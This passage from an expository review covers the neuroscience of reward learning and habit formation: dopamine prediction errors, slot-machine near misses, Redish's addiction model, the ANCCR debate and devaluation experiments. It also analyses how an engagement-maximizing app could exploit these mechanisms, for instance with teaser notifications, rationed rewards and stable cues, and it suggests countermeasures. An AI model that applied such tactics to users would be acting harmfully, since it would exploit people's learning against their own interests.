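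In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) found that monkeys chose to see early whether a large or a small drink was coming, even though they could not use the information. The dopamine neurons that responded to expected drinks also responded when the monkeys expected this information.

The learning rule can treat finding out the outcome as a small extra reward. If that is worth 0.1, the learned value of an app that gives a reward on half of visits settles at 0.6 instead of 0.5, so it beats an app that always gives 0.5. The added value is limited and lasts only as long as the person cares about the answer. An optimizer can easily exploit this, for example by notifying a user that someone has commented without showing the comment, so that the user has to open the app to find out what it says.

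### Near misses and losses disguised as wins

Slot machines have features that change how an outcome looks without changing what it pays. A near miss is a loss that resembles a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. Under the basic prediction-error rule, a player should learn the same thing from it as from any other loss.

In *Gambling near-misses enhance motivation to gamble and recruit win-related brain circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009), 40 volunteers played a simplified slot machine. They found near misses less pleasant than other losses but said they wanted to keep playing more after them. This happened only when the players, rather than the computer, had chosen the winning symbol. In brain scans of 15 people, near misses activated some of the areas that responded to wins.

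Near misses can make people say they want to keep playing, but the evidence that they actually keep people playing is weak. Kassinove and Schare (2001), in *Effects of the "near miss" and the "big win" on persistence at slot machine gambling*, measured how long 180 students kept playing after wins had stopped. Students who had seen near misses on 30% of trials played longer than those who had seen them on 15% or 45%. This doesn't fit well with the idea that each near miss works as a small reward, since the 45% group should then have played longest. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2020), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, tested that idea directly by comparing near misses with losses that looked nothing like a win, first in pigeons and then in people, and found no extra persistence in either species.

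Slot machines that take bets on many lines at once can disguise a loss as a win. A player who bets 20 cents and gets 5 back has lost 15 cents, but the machine plays its winning lights and sounds. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) measured sweating, a sign of arousal, in 40 novices. They sweated about as much after disguised losses as after real wins, and more than after ordinary losses.

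A made-up machine shows what this could do to learning. On each 20-cent play it pays nothing half the time, 5 cents a quarter of the time and 60 cents a quarter of the time. The player's average result is:

0.5 × (−20) + 0.25 × (−15) + 0.25 × (+40) = −3.75 cents

If the player instead registers each disguised loss as a gain of 5 cents, the average becomes +1.25 cents, so the player's expectation settles above zero while the money runs out. Skin responses cannot show that people learn this way, because they measure arousal, not how much a player thinks they have won. But the example shows that a machine can inflate value without relying on unpredictability, by misreporting the outcome to a player who learns normally from the report.

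A program could do this with other measures of success, for example by celebrating a streak of daily visits that has shortened the user's sleep by an hour each night. The user could correct the error by checking the clock, as a gambler could by checking the balance.

### A drug signal that learning cannot cancel

Drugs are a clearer case of value that keeps growing. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish proposed that cocaine and some other drugs chemically trigger a burst of dopamine, whether or not the person expects the drug. If dopamine signals the prediction error, the brain registers every dose as better than expected.

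For a single drug-taking action, ignoring delays, the model replaces the usual error with the larger of two numbers:

error = the larger of (reward − old expectation + boost) and (boost)

The boost is the extra dopamine from the drug. The prediction error can never fall below this boost, so every dose raises the expected reward. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a boost of 0.2, each dose raises the expected reward by at least 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

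The table compares ordinary rewards worth 1 and 1.2 with a drug that has a reward of 1 and a boost of 0.2. All three expectations start at zero.

| Trials | Ordinary reward of 1 | Ordinary reward of 1.2 | Drug: reward of 1, boost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.66 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 20.66 |

For the first ten trials, the drug is indistinguishable from a slightly better ordinary reward. The expected value of the ordinary reward then stops rising once it matches the reward, while the expected value of the drug keeps rising by 0.02 a dose without limit, because the drug's prediction error cannot fall below a minimum. If the boost were simply added to the reward and learning could cancel it, the drug's expected value would settle at 1.2.

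In Redish's simulations, a longer history of drug use made the simulated animal more likely to choose the drug over a given alternative, although a large enough alternative could still outweigh it. The model therefore predicts that paying people to stay off a drug works best early in their drug use. Making rewards harder to get also reduced drug use less steeply than it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. The model also predicts that experienced animals have two dopamine responses, one to the cue and one to the drug itself. Redish pointed to recordings from rats trained with cocaine that showed both.

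Redish did not believe the growth was really unlimited, and expected the body to adapt. In a variant of the model, each dose made all dopamine signals 1% less effective. The main results were similar, but every value stayed finite.

### Experiments on blocking

Blocking, in which an older cue keeps an animal from learning about a new one, is a sharper test. Redish predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine, since the drug's dopamine boost should produce a prediction error even when the animal expects the drug.

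*Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, 2007) tested this in rats and found that blocking did occur with cocaine. This result contradicts the simplest form of the model, while the nicotine experiment by Jaffe and colleagues partly supported it.

Later models changed Redish's mechanism. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) added a reward threshold that rises after long drug use, and this version predicts blocking for cocaine. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* predicts blocking only after extensive training with the first cue. After moderate training, the more flexible, cognitive levels of the decision system have finished learning, but lower levels continue to learn about the new cue. An experiment that finds blocking could therefore count against Redish's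 model without ruling out a drug-induced boost to the prediction error at some level of the system.

Other findings make it unlikely that cocaine has unlimited value. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* examined why rats will work so hard for cocaine when each dose takes more work than the last. When the rats had to wait ten minutes after every reward, long enough for the drug's stimulant effect to wear off, they worked much less for cocaine and no less for sweetened water, so that they worked about equally hard for both. Part of cocaine's apparent value had come from the drug making the rats more active. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* cites studies in which mice lacking dopamine still came to prefer cocaine, so dopamine may not be necessary for that preference.

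Experiments in rats directly support the underlying idea that an artificial dopamine signal can drive learning, even if cocaine does not do so in the simple way that Redish proposed. When researchers use light to switch on dopamine neurons as an expected reward arrives, the rats learn about a cue that blocking would normally have kept them from learning about.

### Whether a screen could act like a drug

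People can learn to expect whatever a screen shows them, so a bright animation that adds 0.2 to the pleasure of a visit belongs in the table's column for an ordinary reward of 1.2. The animation makes the app more valuable, perhaps too valuable, but the expectation stops rising when it reaches 1.2.

To match the drug column, a program would have to deliver a reward 0.2 higher than the user expects on every visit. With a learning rate of 0.1, the reward would have to grow by 0.02 each time and reach about 21 after a thousand visits. The drug produces the same growth with a constant dose. Varying the content doesn't solve the problem, because a user who can't guess the next clip can still learn how good the average clip is.

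The minimum error in Redish's formula also means that the drug never registers as a disappointment, however poor the experience. The closest equivalent on a screen is a disguised loss, which presents a bad outcome with the signs of a good one. But only some losses are disguised, and the value the disguise creates has a limit.

### Gambling on Parkinson's medication

The strongest evidence that dopamine can cause compulsive behaviour in people comes from the treatment of Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Many patients take a dopamine agonist, a drug that activates dopamine receptors. *Pathological gambling caused by drugs used to treat Parkinson disease* (Dodd, Klos and colleagues, 2005) describes 11 patients who developed severe gambling problems while taking one. Several began gambling within months of starting the drug or raising the dose, and some stopped once they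 came off it.

Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, assessed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics. They found compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour or binge eating in 17.1% of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of the others. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But given this difference and the timing of the behaviours in individual patients, it is hard to doubt that the drugs can cause them.

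It is less clear that the drugs work by exaggerating surprise. An agonist acts for hours and adds no burst of dopamine when a gambler wins. One explanation is that it masks the brief dips that normally follow a loss, so patients learn too little from losing. Most patients on agonists also developed none of the four problems, so the effect seems to depend on an existing susceptibility.

Experiments with levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, have given mixed results. *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* (Grogan, Isotalus and colleagues, 2019) reviews an early experiment in which Parkinson's patients learned better from positive than from negative feedback when medicated, and better from negative feedback when not. The difference appeared only in a later test without feedback, so the drug may have changed how patients chose rather than how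 they learned. In healthy young people, levodopa made learning worse on one task, perhaps because they already had about the right amount of dopamine.

Grogan and colleagues then gave levodopa after learning, to test its effect on choosing alone. Their 31 volunteers, all 65 or older, learned which symbols tended to win or lose 20 pence. A day later they took 150 mg of levodopa or a placebo and chose between the symbols without feedback. Each person went through the procedure twice, once with each treatment. The drug made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.37), and the data were about 3.6 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. However, the volunteers had not learned the symbols well, which left little for a drug to change. *Effects of L-dopa during Auditory Instrumental Learning in Humans* describes a study in which people took the drug during learning. They predicted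 rewards about as well as people who took a placebo.

These null results undermine the popular idea that more dopamine simply means stronger learning. They do not refute the prediction-error theory, because levodopa raises the supply of dopamine over hours, while the theory concerns bursts that last less than a second.

### The dispute over what dopamine signals

The arithmetic so far depends on dopamine carrying a prediction error. Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, has proposed a rival theory called ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". A learner in a prediction-error model starts from a cue and predicts what will follow, whereas a learner in ANCCR waits for something important, such as a reward, and then looks back at what came before it. In this theory, dopamine signals that an event may have a causal link worth learning.

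The theory led to an unexpected prediction about timing, which Burke and colleagues tested in 101 mice. According to Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, the mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water. For some, this happened every 60 seconds, and for others every 600 seconds. The mice with the longer gaps began licking at the tone after about a tenth as many pairings, so both groups needed the same total time. If a reward teaches one unit at the shorter gap and ten at the longer one, an hour of training gives the same result either way:

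60 rewards × 1 unit = 6 rewards × 10 units = 60 units

Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule. The rule also held when the researchers paired a tone with a mild shock, but not when the mice waited an hour between rewards.

Nautilus' *New Theory of Learning Upends the Lessons of Pavlov's Dog* (2026) compared the result to the diminishing returns of cramming for an exam. Namboodiri told Dolan that the result goes further than diminishing returns, because varying the number of pairings over a 20-fold range within a fixed period had no effect on how much the mice learned.

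In one version of the experiment, which resembles gambling, the researchers played the tone every 60 seconds but gave sugar water only 10% of the time (UCSF, 2026). These mice needed far fewer rewards before the tone alone triggered dopamine. Under the rule, mice learn more from each reward when rewards are rarer, but the total they learn in an hour stays the same. The experiment is probably the source of the claim that rare rewards teach a habit more deeply, but the mice were learning what a tone meant, and the researchers did not measure whether they would find it hard to stop seeking sugar.

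Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended the prediction-error account of dopamine with an experiment on 30 mice. At first, water followed an odour 75% of the time and never came without it. The researchers then gave some mice extra water without any signal, and gave others the same extra water after a new odour.

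A common measure of how informative a cue is subtracts the chance of reward without the cue from the chance with it. For the original odour, this fell from 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 to 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 in both groups. If this measure governed learning, both groups should have lost interest in the odour equally. However, mice that got unannounced water licked less at the original odour, while mice that got announced water licked as much as before. The dopamine response to the odour shrank in both groups, but less in the mice that got announced water. ANCCR's backward-looking measure was also the same for both groups, so Qian and colleagues concluded that it could not explain the difference.

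A prediction-error model could account for these responses once it included what a mouse expects between trials. The dopamine response to a cue then reflects how much better the cue is than waiting. Suppose waiting is worth 0.1 and the odour 0.7, an improvement of 0.6. If water often arrives without a cue, waiting might be worth 0.4, and the improvement shrinks to 0.3 even though the odour is as reliable as before. When another odour announces the extra water, the value of waiting rises less, so the improvement shrinks less.

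Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) replied in support of ANCCR in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They trained mice on two tones, each followed by sugar half the time. For one group, they then played only the first tone, without sugar, until the mice stopped responding. When the sugar returned, these mice relearned within a few trials. For another group, the first tone also went unrewarded, but the second continued to bring sugar. These mice relearned the first tone as slowly as if it were new, and 40% never relearned it.

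ANCCR explains this through the memory it proposes, which records how often the cue came before a reward. The learner converts this into a prediction using Bayes' rule:

chance of reward after cue = chance that cue came before reward × (rate of rewards ÷ rate of cues)

If every reward follows a tone but only a tenth of tones bring a reward, the prediction is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. When rewards stop completely, the prediction falls to zero, but the first term, the share of rewards that follow a tone, stays at 1 because no new rewards arrive to change it. The response returns as soon as rewards do. Only rewards that arrive without the tone can reduce the first term. In line with this, the memory survived when Jeong and colleagues suppressed dopamine as those rewards arrived. Rewards without the tone also erased the memory when they came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding. Jeong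 and colleagues argue that the rival models they tested cannot explain this.

The dispute remains open. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports on mouse experiments by Qian's co-author Naoshige Uchida and colleagues. When the researchers activated one type of neuron that feeds into dopamine neurons, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quiet, even in untrained mice. In effect, the dopamine neurons subtracted what had just happened from what was happening now, which is close to the calculation that prediction-error models require. Namboodiri replied that the finding does not completely rule out ANCCR, and Uchida accepts that prediction errors are only part of reward learning.

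### What each account implies for timing

The two accounts give different advice to an optimizer that controls when cues and rewards arrive, assuming that mouse results carry over to people.

| What the optimizer does | If dopamine signals prediction errors | If ANCCR is right |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces rewards ten times further apart | Standard models predict no tenfold gain per reward | Each reward teaches about ten times as much, and total learning over the same time is unchanged |
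| Gives rewards without a notification | Waiting becomes more valuable, so a notification adds less | The remembered link between notification and reward weakens |
| Sends notifications that bring nothing | The user's expectation falls, though many models keep the old learning for its original context | The response fades but the link survives and returns quickly |

ANCCR gives an optimizer more reason to ration its excellent clips. If one an hour teaches the user to respond to a notification as well as ten do, a program with few excellent clips could spread them out without weakening the learning. But the mice were thirsty and held in place. A person who gets only one good clip an hour can close the app, and a program scored on time spent would then score lower.

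Both accounts suggest that an operator could weaken a notification's pull by letting users come across the same good content without a notification. Making notifications less rewarding would work less well, since the old response could return with the first rewarding notification.

Timing also changes the shape of the dopamine signal. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025), played mice a tone whose pitch changed steadily as a reward approached. Dopamine climbed as the pitch changed when the average gap between trials was 8 seconds, but not when it was 55 seconds. A tone of constant pitch produced no climb even with short gaps. A progress bar in a fast-moving game resembles the changing tone with short gaps. However, the steepness of the climb was unrelated to how the mice's licking built up, so a rising dopamine signal isn't evidence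 that the animal is getting hooked.

### Evidence level

Two effects reach level 2: intermittent reward makes people persist after rewards have stopped, and an uncertain prize motivates them. Losses disguised as wins also reach level 2 for their effect on arousal. The evidence that near misses prolong play is at the same level but contradictory. The timing rule that Burke and colleagues found is at level 1, as is Redish's uncancellable boost. Cocaine may not produce that boost in the form he proposed, and nothing on a screen is known to produce it. The Parkinson's findings concern people, but a drug caused the behaviour, so they do not raise the level for any program. Level 3 would require an experiment showing an optimizer discovering that unpredictability itself keeps people coming back, and no experiment has shown this yet.

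## Habits and cues that outlast their reward

Intermittent rewards can make people slow to notice that an app has become worthless to them. Habit could keep them opening the app even after they notice. If this were common, an optimizer scored on visits would need good content only until visiting became automatic.

### From outcome to situation

The commuter first opens the video app because they expect to enjoy it, but after many repetitions, just sitting down on the train can prompt them to open it. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) review evidence that settings, times of day and earlier actions in a sequence can all trigger habits, even when the person is not pursuing the goal the action once served. For example, someone who unlocks their phone to check the weather might open the video app out of habit.

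A habitual tap looks the same as a deliberate one, so researchers use outcome devaluation to tell them apart. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains why the test is run without food. The experimenter spoils one food for the rat away from the lever, then returns the rat to a lever that no longer delivers anything. If the lever still delivered food, the rat could learn from pressing it that it now brings something unpleasant, and might stop for that reason alone. When no food comes, a rat that presses less for the spoiled food than for another food must remember what each press used to bring and consider what it wants now.

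Experimenters feed human volunteers a snack until they want no more, disconnect an electrode that used to shock them, or announce that a token has lost its value.

### Habits that need no reward

In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that habits form because repetition strengthens the link between a situation and an action, whether or not the action is rewarded. The traditional explanation is that reward strengthens the link. The three researchers supported their proposal with a computer simulation and did not test people or animals, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019). In a separate chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace the idea that repetition forms habits to early psychologists, including William James.

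Reward still matters in this account because it determines which action a person repeats in the first place. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how the action can then outlast the reward. Suppose the commuter can open the app, which is worth 1 to them, or look out of the window, which is worth 0.5. Each morning they choose the option with the higher score:

score = current worth + habit strength

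Both habit strengths start at 0. After each choice, the habit strength of the chosen option moves 5% of the way towards 1, and that of the other option moves 5% of the way towards 0. The app wins on the first morning and on every morning after that, so after *n* mornings its habit strength is:

habit strength = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

This comes to 0.40 after 10 mornings and 0.92 after 50. Now the comedian leaves, and the commuter knows that the app is worth 0. With these scores for the app and 0.5 for the window, the commuter looks out of the window after 10 mornings of practice but opens the app after 50, despite knowing that it has nothing they want.

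Dull visits strengthen this habit, but an interruption can end it. If the phone is away for repair and the commuter looks out of the window for five mornings, the app's score falls to 0.71 and the window's rises to 0.73, so the commuter leaves the phone alone even after getting it back.

Repetition may not fully explain habits. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a colour-sorting experiment in which how recently people had made a response predicted their behaviour better than how often they had made it. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports evidence that people use both reward-driven learning and planned sequences of actions, and concludes that what researchers call habits probably combine several strategies.

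### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

If repetition strengthens habits, the brain needs some way to register that an action was not yet routine. The obvious candidate is an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the situation predicted it. For the action just taken:

action prediction error = 1 − old habit strength

The action prediction error is large when someone first takes an action in a new situation and close to zero once the action is routine. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal in mice that follows this pattern.

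In their experiment, thirsty mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to one side if the tones were mostly low and to the other if they were mostly high. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions. In the ventral striatum, dopamine responded to reward, consistent with the theory of reward prediction errors. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and it barely responded to reward.

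The signal in the tail reflected more than movement. It shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in how they moved did not explain this. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the signal grew again, even though the mice were making a familiar movement. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not detectably change the signal.

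Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice chose a side in response to certain sounds. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose that side. Triggering the release later, when the outcome arrived, had no such effect. The mice also showed no preference for a place where they received the stimulation, so the stimulation seems to have strengthened the action without being pleasant.

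A learner that only repeats its past choices cannot find the right answer. Greenstreet and colleagues simulated such a learner, and it kept choosing left and right at random, as it had before. Combining it with a reward learner produced faster learning than the reward learner achieved alone. The mice in the study seemed to rely more on repetition as they improved. Silencing the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but it increasingly disrupted their choices once they were right more than about 65% of the time.

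The case for a purely value-free signal is weaker because the researchers excluded eight mice whose recordings did respond to reward. They did so because other laboratories had not seen such responses in this region, and they examined six of the brains to check that the probes had missed the region. The experiments also studied how mice learn a task, so they do not show that mice would keep working for water they no longer wanted.

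### The same mistake again

Collins found signs of a similar process in people. A combination of working memory and a habit-like process best explained seven datasets in which participants learned which of three keys went with each picture. They learned between two and six pictures at a time, and the larger sets overloaded their working memory.

Each picture had two wrong keys. When people who learn from failure make a mistake, they should tend to press the wrong key they have tried less often. People did this with small sets of pictures. With six pictures, the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included sets of this size. In two datasets, it reversed late in learning, and people tended to repeat the mistake they had made more often.

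In the best-fitting model, this came from a slow process that strengthens the link between the picture and the key just pressed equally after "correct" and "incorrect" feedback. On its own, this process would perform no better than chance. But working memory guides enough early choices to the right key that the slow process starts repeating them, and the result looks like ordinary learning from reward. Results from 34 people who completed a version of the task with unreliable feedback supported the same model.

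Collins does not rule out some true reward learning in the background, because a model with all three processes could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, though it fitted less well. If the result holds outside the laboratory, people with a lot to keep track of will repeat past choices with less regard to how they turned out. A cluttered, fast-changing interface could put people in that position.

### Five failed attempts to train a habit

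Extended training makes rats keep acting for something they have stopped wanting, but neither study shows that practice does this to people. The main evidence in people was a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues. After one day of pressing keys for snacks, people pressed less for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, but after three days they kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. The last two closely copied the 2009 study.

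| Task | People | Shorter practice | Longer practice | Did longer practice make people less flexible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | No |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | No consistent effect |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | No |
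| Press a key for M&M's or corn chips | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | No |
| Press a key for M&M's or popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | No |

People adjusted well in all five experiments. When the experimenters disconnected one of the two shock electrodes, for example, responses to the signal for that side fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other side. In each of the last three, the data were about four times as likely if longer practice made no difference as if it did.

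Some people, especially in the snack experiments, kept pressing for the devalued outcome regardless of how much they had practiced. Two other teams that repeated the 2009 study found the same and suggested that a single day of the task is enough to create habits.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tested a simpler explanation, that these people still wanted the snack, since someone who is full may be happy to earn food for later. They therefore used money instead of food, and devalued an outcome by making it cost participants money. Among 107 students, longer practice again had no significant effect. Those who changed their behaviour only slightly were now a minority, 36 students. About 77% of students with three days of practice clearly adjusted, compared with 56% of those with one day, the opposite of what habit formation should have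 produced.

Students who kept pressing tended to rate the devalued outcome as less unpleasant. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar link when they reanalysed the two other teams' data. The correlation in their own experiment was only 0.32, so lingering desire or misunderstanding may explain only part of the apparent habit.

Contingency degradation, another standard test, has done no better. In this test, the reward starts to arrive whether or not the person acts, and a person acting out of habit should keep acting. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that the test did not detect habits after three days of training. De Wit and colleagues suspect that human devaluation tests mainly measure how well people plan. They cite studies in which people's scores for model-based learning, but not for model-free learning, predicted how they did on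 such tests.

### Habits under time pressure

People could also have a habit that doesn't show because they usually stop themselves in time. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on 22 volunteers, who learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, the volunteers needed an average of 44 trials to learn the new pairings, compared with 40 when they had barely practised the old ones. The four days of practice therefore seemed to have left no habit.

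In the next stage, the volunteers had to press a key exactly on the last of four tones, and the symbol appeared at an unpredictable moment up to 1.2 seconds before that tone. When they had less than about 0.3 seconds to prepare, they guessed. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key, and with more time they usually pressed the new one. During the first 0.3 seconds in which an accurate response was possible, old-key errors were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice.

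Hardwick proposes that a person who sees the symbol automatically prepares the old response, and that a planned response replaces it a moment later. The person makes whichever response is ready when they move. Suppose the old response is ready after 0.4 seconds and the planned one after 0.6. The habit then shows only if the person moves in the 0.2 seconds between those times. If more practice makes the old response ready after 0.35 seconds, the gap widens to 0.25 seconds and the habit shows more often, although it is no harder to override.

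A second group of 14 people practised for 20 days and 20,000 trials, and their results fitted this account. Under time pressure, they pressed the old key more often than the four-day group, by about as much as the model predicted from their greater speed alone. They also made more of these errors than the four-day group when they had no time limit, probably because they kept up the fast pace they had practised. A designer may therefore not need to set a time limit for a well-practised action, because people may hurry without one.

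Other teams have replicated the main result several times, but it may not extend to deciding to leave a phone alone. Hardwick's volunteers had to press a key, and the habit determined which one. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same six days of training and the same time limits. They then asked one group (29 people) to hold back responses whose outcome had lost its value, and the other (28 people) to switch to a different response. The two tests gave different results.

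Rafei and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which one day of practice produced much stronger signs of habit when people had to switch than when they had to hold back. In that experiment, heavy practice made holding back harder only for pairings people had known since long before the study, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Years of opening the same app may therefore make holding back harder in a way that a few days of laboratory practice cannot.

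### How long habits take in daily life

Everyday habits take longer to form than most experiments last. Lally and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to repeat a new behaviour, such as eating a piece of fruit with lunch, once a day for 12 weeks and to rate how automatic it felt. The ratings typically took 66 days to level off, with a range of 18 to 254 days. The upper figure is three times the length of the study, so it comes from extending a fitted curve. De Wit and colleagues cite this result as a reason their own training may have been too short.

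*What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (Buyalskaya and colleagues, 2023) used records of behaviour instead of ratings, with more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and more than 40 million of hand-washing in hospitals. A program learned which circumstances predicted each person's behaviour, and the researchers treated a habit as formed when the predictions stopped improving. Gym habits typically took months to form, and hand-washing habits took weeks.

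The number of opportunities may explain much of this difference, since a hospital worker can wash their hands dozens of times in a shift. Opening an app is closer to hand-washing than to a gym visit in how often people can do it. Predictability is an imperfect sign of habit, because a person who deliberately goes to the gym every Monday is also predictable. But the more predictable gym-goers responded less to a promotion meant to increase attendance, as we would expect if their visits depended less on reward.

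For phones, the best evidence comes from a randomized experiment with about 2,000 American adults, reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022). For 20 days, one group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their time on social media, YouTube and web browsers. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used these apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

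About a third of the reduction in app use persisted at first after the payments stopped. If each day's use depended only on what the apps offered that day, the whole reduction should have disappeared. Past use therefore seems to increase present use, which economists call habit. The result does not show that a cue triggered the use or that people no longer enjoyed it. Some people may have kept using the apps less because they had found other things to do.

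Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This is roughly the share of use that people would give up if they could stick to their own plans, so it bears on whether they endorse the time they spend. It is different from the share of use that is habitual.

A field experiment with popcorn comes closer to a devaluation test outside the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues recount that people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more there, even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of their cinema habit made no difference. The popcorn was equally stale in both places, so the setting seems to have mattered more than the taste.

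### Wanting that a cue triggers

A cue can also make people act by bringing a reward to mind. In Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, a cue that someone has learned to associate with a reward makes them more likely to take an action that earns the reward. They can learn separately that the reward follows the cue (Pavlovian learning) and that the action earns the reward (instrumental learning). Unlike a habit, transfer doesn't require practising the action in the presence of the cue.

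De Wit and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could press a left key for popcorn or a right key for M&M's. They pressed the left key more often when a signal they had learned to associate with popcorn appeared, even after the experimenters had devalued the snack. Without the signal, the same people took the lower value into account, so they evidently knew what they wanted even when the signal swayed their choice. In studies of this kind, the effect appears even after minimal training, unlike the habits that researchers have struggled to produce.

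A notification sound that has often come before messages from friends may prompt someone to open a messaging app even when they have had enough conversation for the day. The sound could also draw them to an app they have just installed, if they expect the same kind of messages there.

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) reviews experiments that changed the value of an outcome after training to see how far the cue kept its effect. The objection to the snack experiments applies to these too, because people who are full may still want to earn popcorn for later. Participants also choose between two keys that take equally little effort to press, so a cue that changes their choice may still be too weak to pull someone away from dinner.

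### What an optimizer could control

An app controls several of the conditions that favour habits. It can supply a stable cue by sending a notification with the same sound at the same time each evening. It can create many occasions a day to repeat the action. It can also reduce the action to a single tap, which leaves little time for a planned response to replace the habitual one.

Two findings from animal research suggest further methods. According to de Wit and colleagues, rewards that become available after a certain time produce less flexible behaviour than rewards that depend on the number of responses. Checking for messages is already rewarded in the first way. Rats that can choose between two responses during training stay flexible even after a great deal of practice. A full-screen notification with one button is closer to the conditions in which rats form habits than a home screen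 with thirty icons.

An optimizer might still fail to find these methods. If it compares versions of an app over two weeks, it will miss a habit that takes 66 days to form. Its experiments can also interfere with the habit, because each change to a button or a notification time disturbs the cue the habit depends on. A program that keeps its rewards and timing unpredictable to hold people's curiosity loses some of the stability that would make their visits automatic.

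The app has little control over the rest of the commuter's day. The commuter may start travelling with a colleague, or take a job within walking distance and stop taking the train. The popcorn experiment suggests that a habit tied to one place may not survive such a move. Phone habits are harder to disrupt than cinema habits, though, because people carry their phones with them, and the lock screen looks the same in the new office as it did on the train.

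If Hardwick's explanation holds for phones, an operator could weaken a habit by adding a delay of about a second before an app opens, with a button to cancel. The delay would allow time for the planned response to form. It would probably not stop every slip, since Hardwick's volunteers occasionally pressed the old key even with 0.9 to 1.2 seconds to prepare.

Forming a habit is not harmful in itself. Hospitals, for example, want their staff to wash their hands out of habit. A habit becomes a learning vulnerability when the action no longer serves the person but whoever controls the cue keeps prompting it.

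### Evidence levels

The evidence for habit reaches level 2. Controlled experiments show that practice makes people prepare an old response automatically, and that when people temporarily cut their phone use, part of the reduction lasts. The stronger claim, that more practice makes people keep acting for an outcome they no longer want, has level 1 support from studies of rats, but most attempts to show it in people have failed.

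Cues also reach level 2, because a learned signal can shift people's choices towards a reward that has lost its value, at least when little is at stake. Neither habits nor cues reach level 3, because researchers rather than a program arranged the practice and the cues.

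## When planning gives way, and its link to compulsion

Hardwick's volunteers pressed the old key mainly when they had too little time to work out the new one. Habits and stored values matter most when planning fails to overrule them, so a system that could keep people from planning would not need to strengthen their habits. Several studies have found that people who plan less in a laboratory game report more compulsive behaviour. This raises the possibility that people who plan less are easier to exploit.

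### One trial of the two-step task

The game is the two-step task, one of the tests that Nebe and colleagues compared. *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations* (Seow, Benoit and colleagues, 2021) used a version in which the player first chooses one of two rockets. Rocket A flies to the red planet on 70% of trips and to the blue planet on 30%, and rocket B does the reverse. On arrival the player picks one of two aliens, each with its own chance of giving treasure. These chances drift slowly, so the better planet changes during the session.

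Suppose the player takes rocket A, lands on the blue planet by a rare trip and gets treasure there. A model-free learner has just had a reward after choosing rocket A, so they choose it again. A planner concludes that the blue planet is worth another visit and switches to rocket B, which usually goes there. If the planner now puts the chance of treasure at 0.6 on the blue planet and 0.4 on the red one, the rockets compare as follows:

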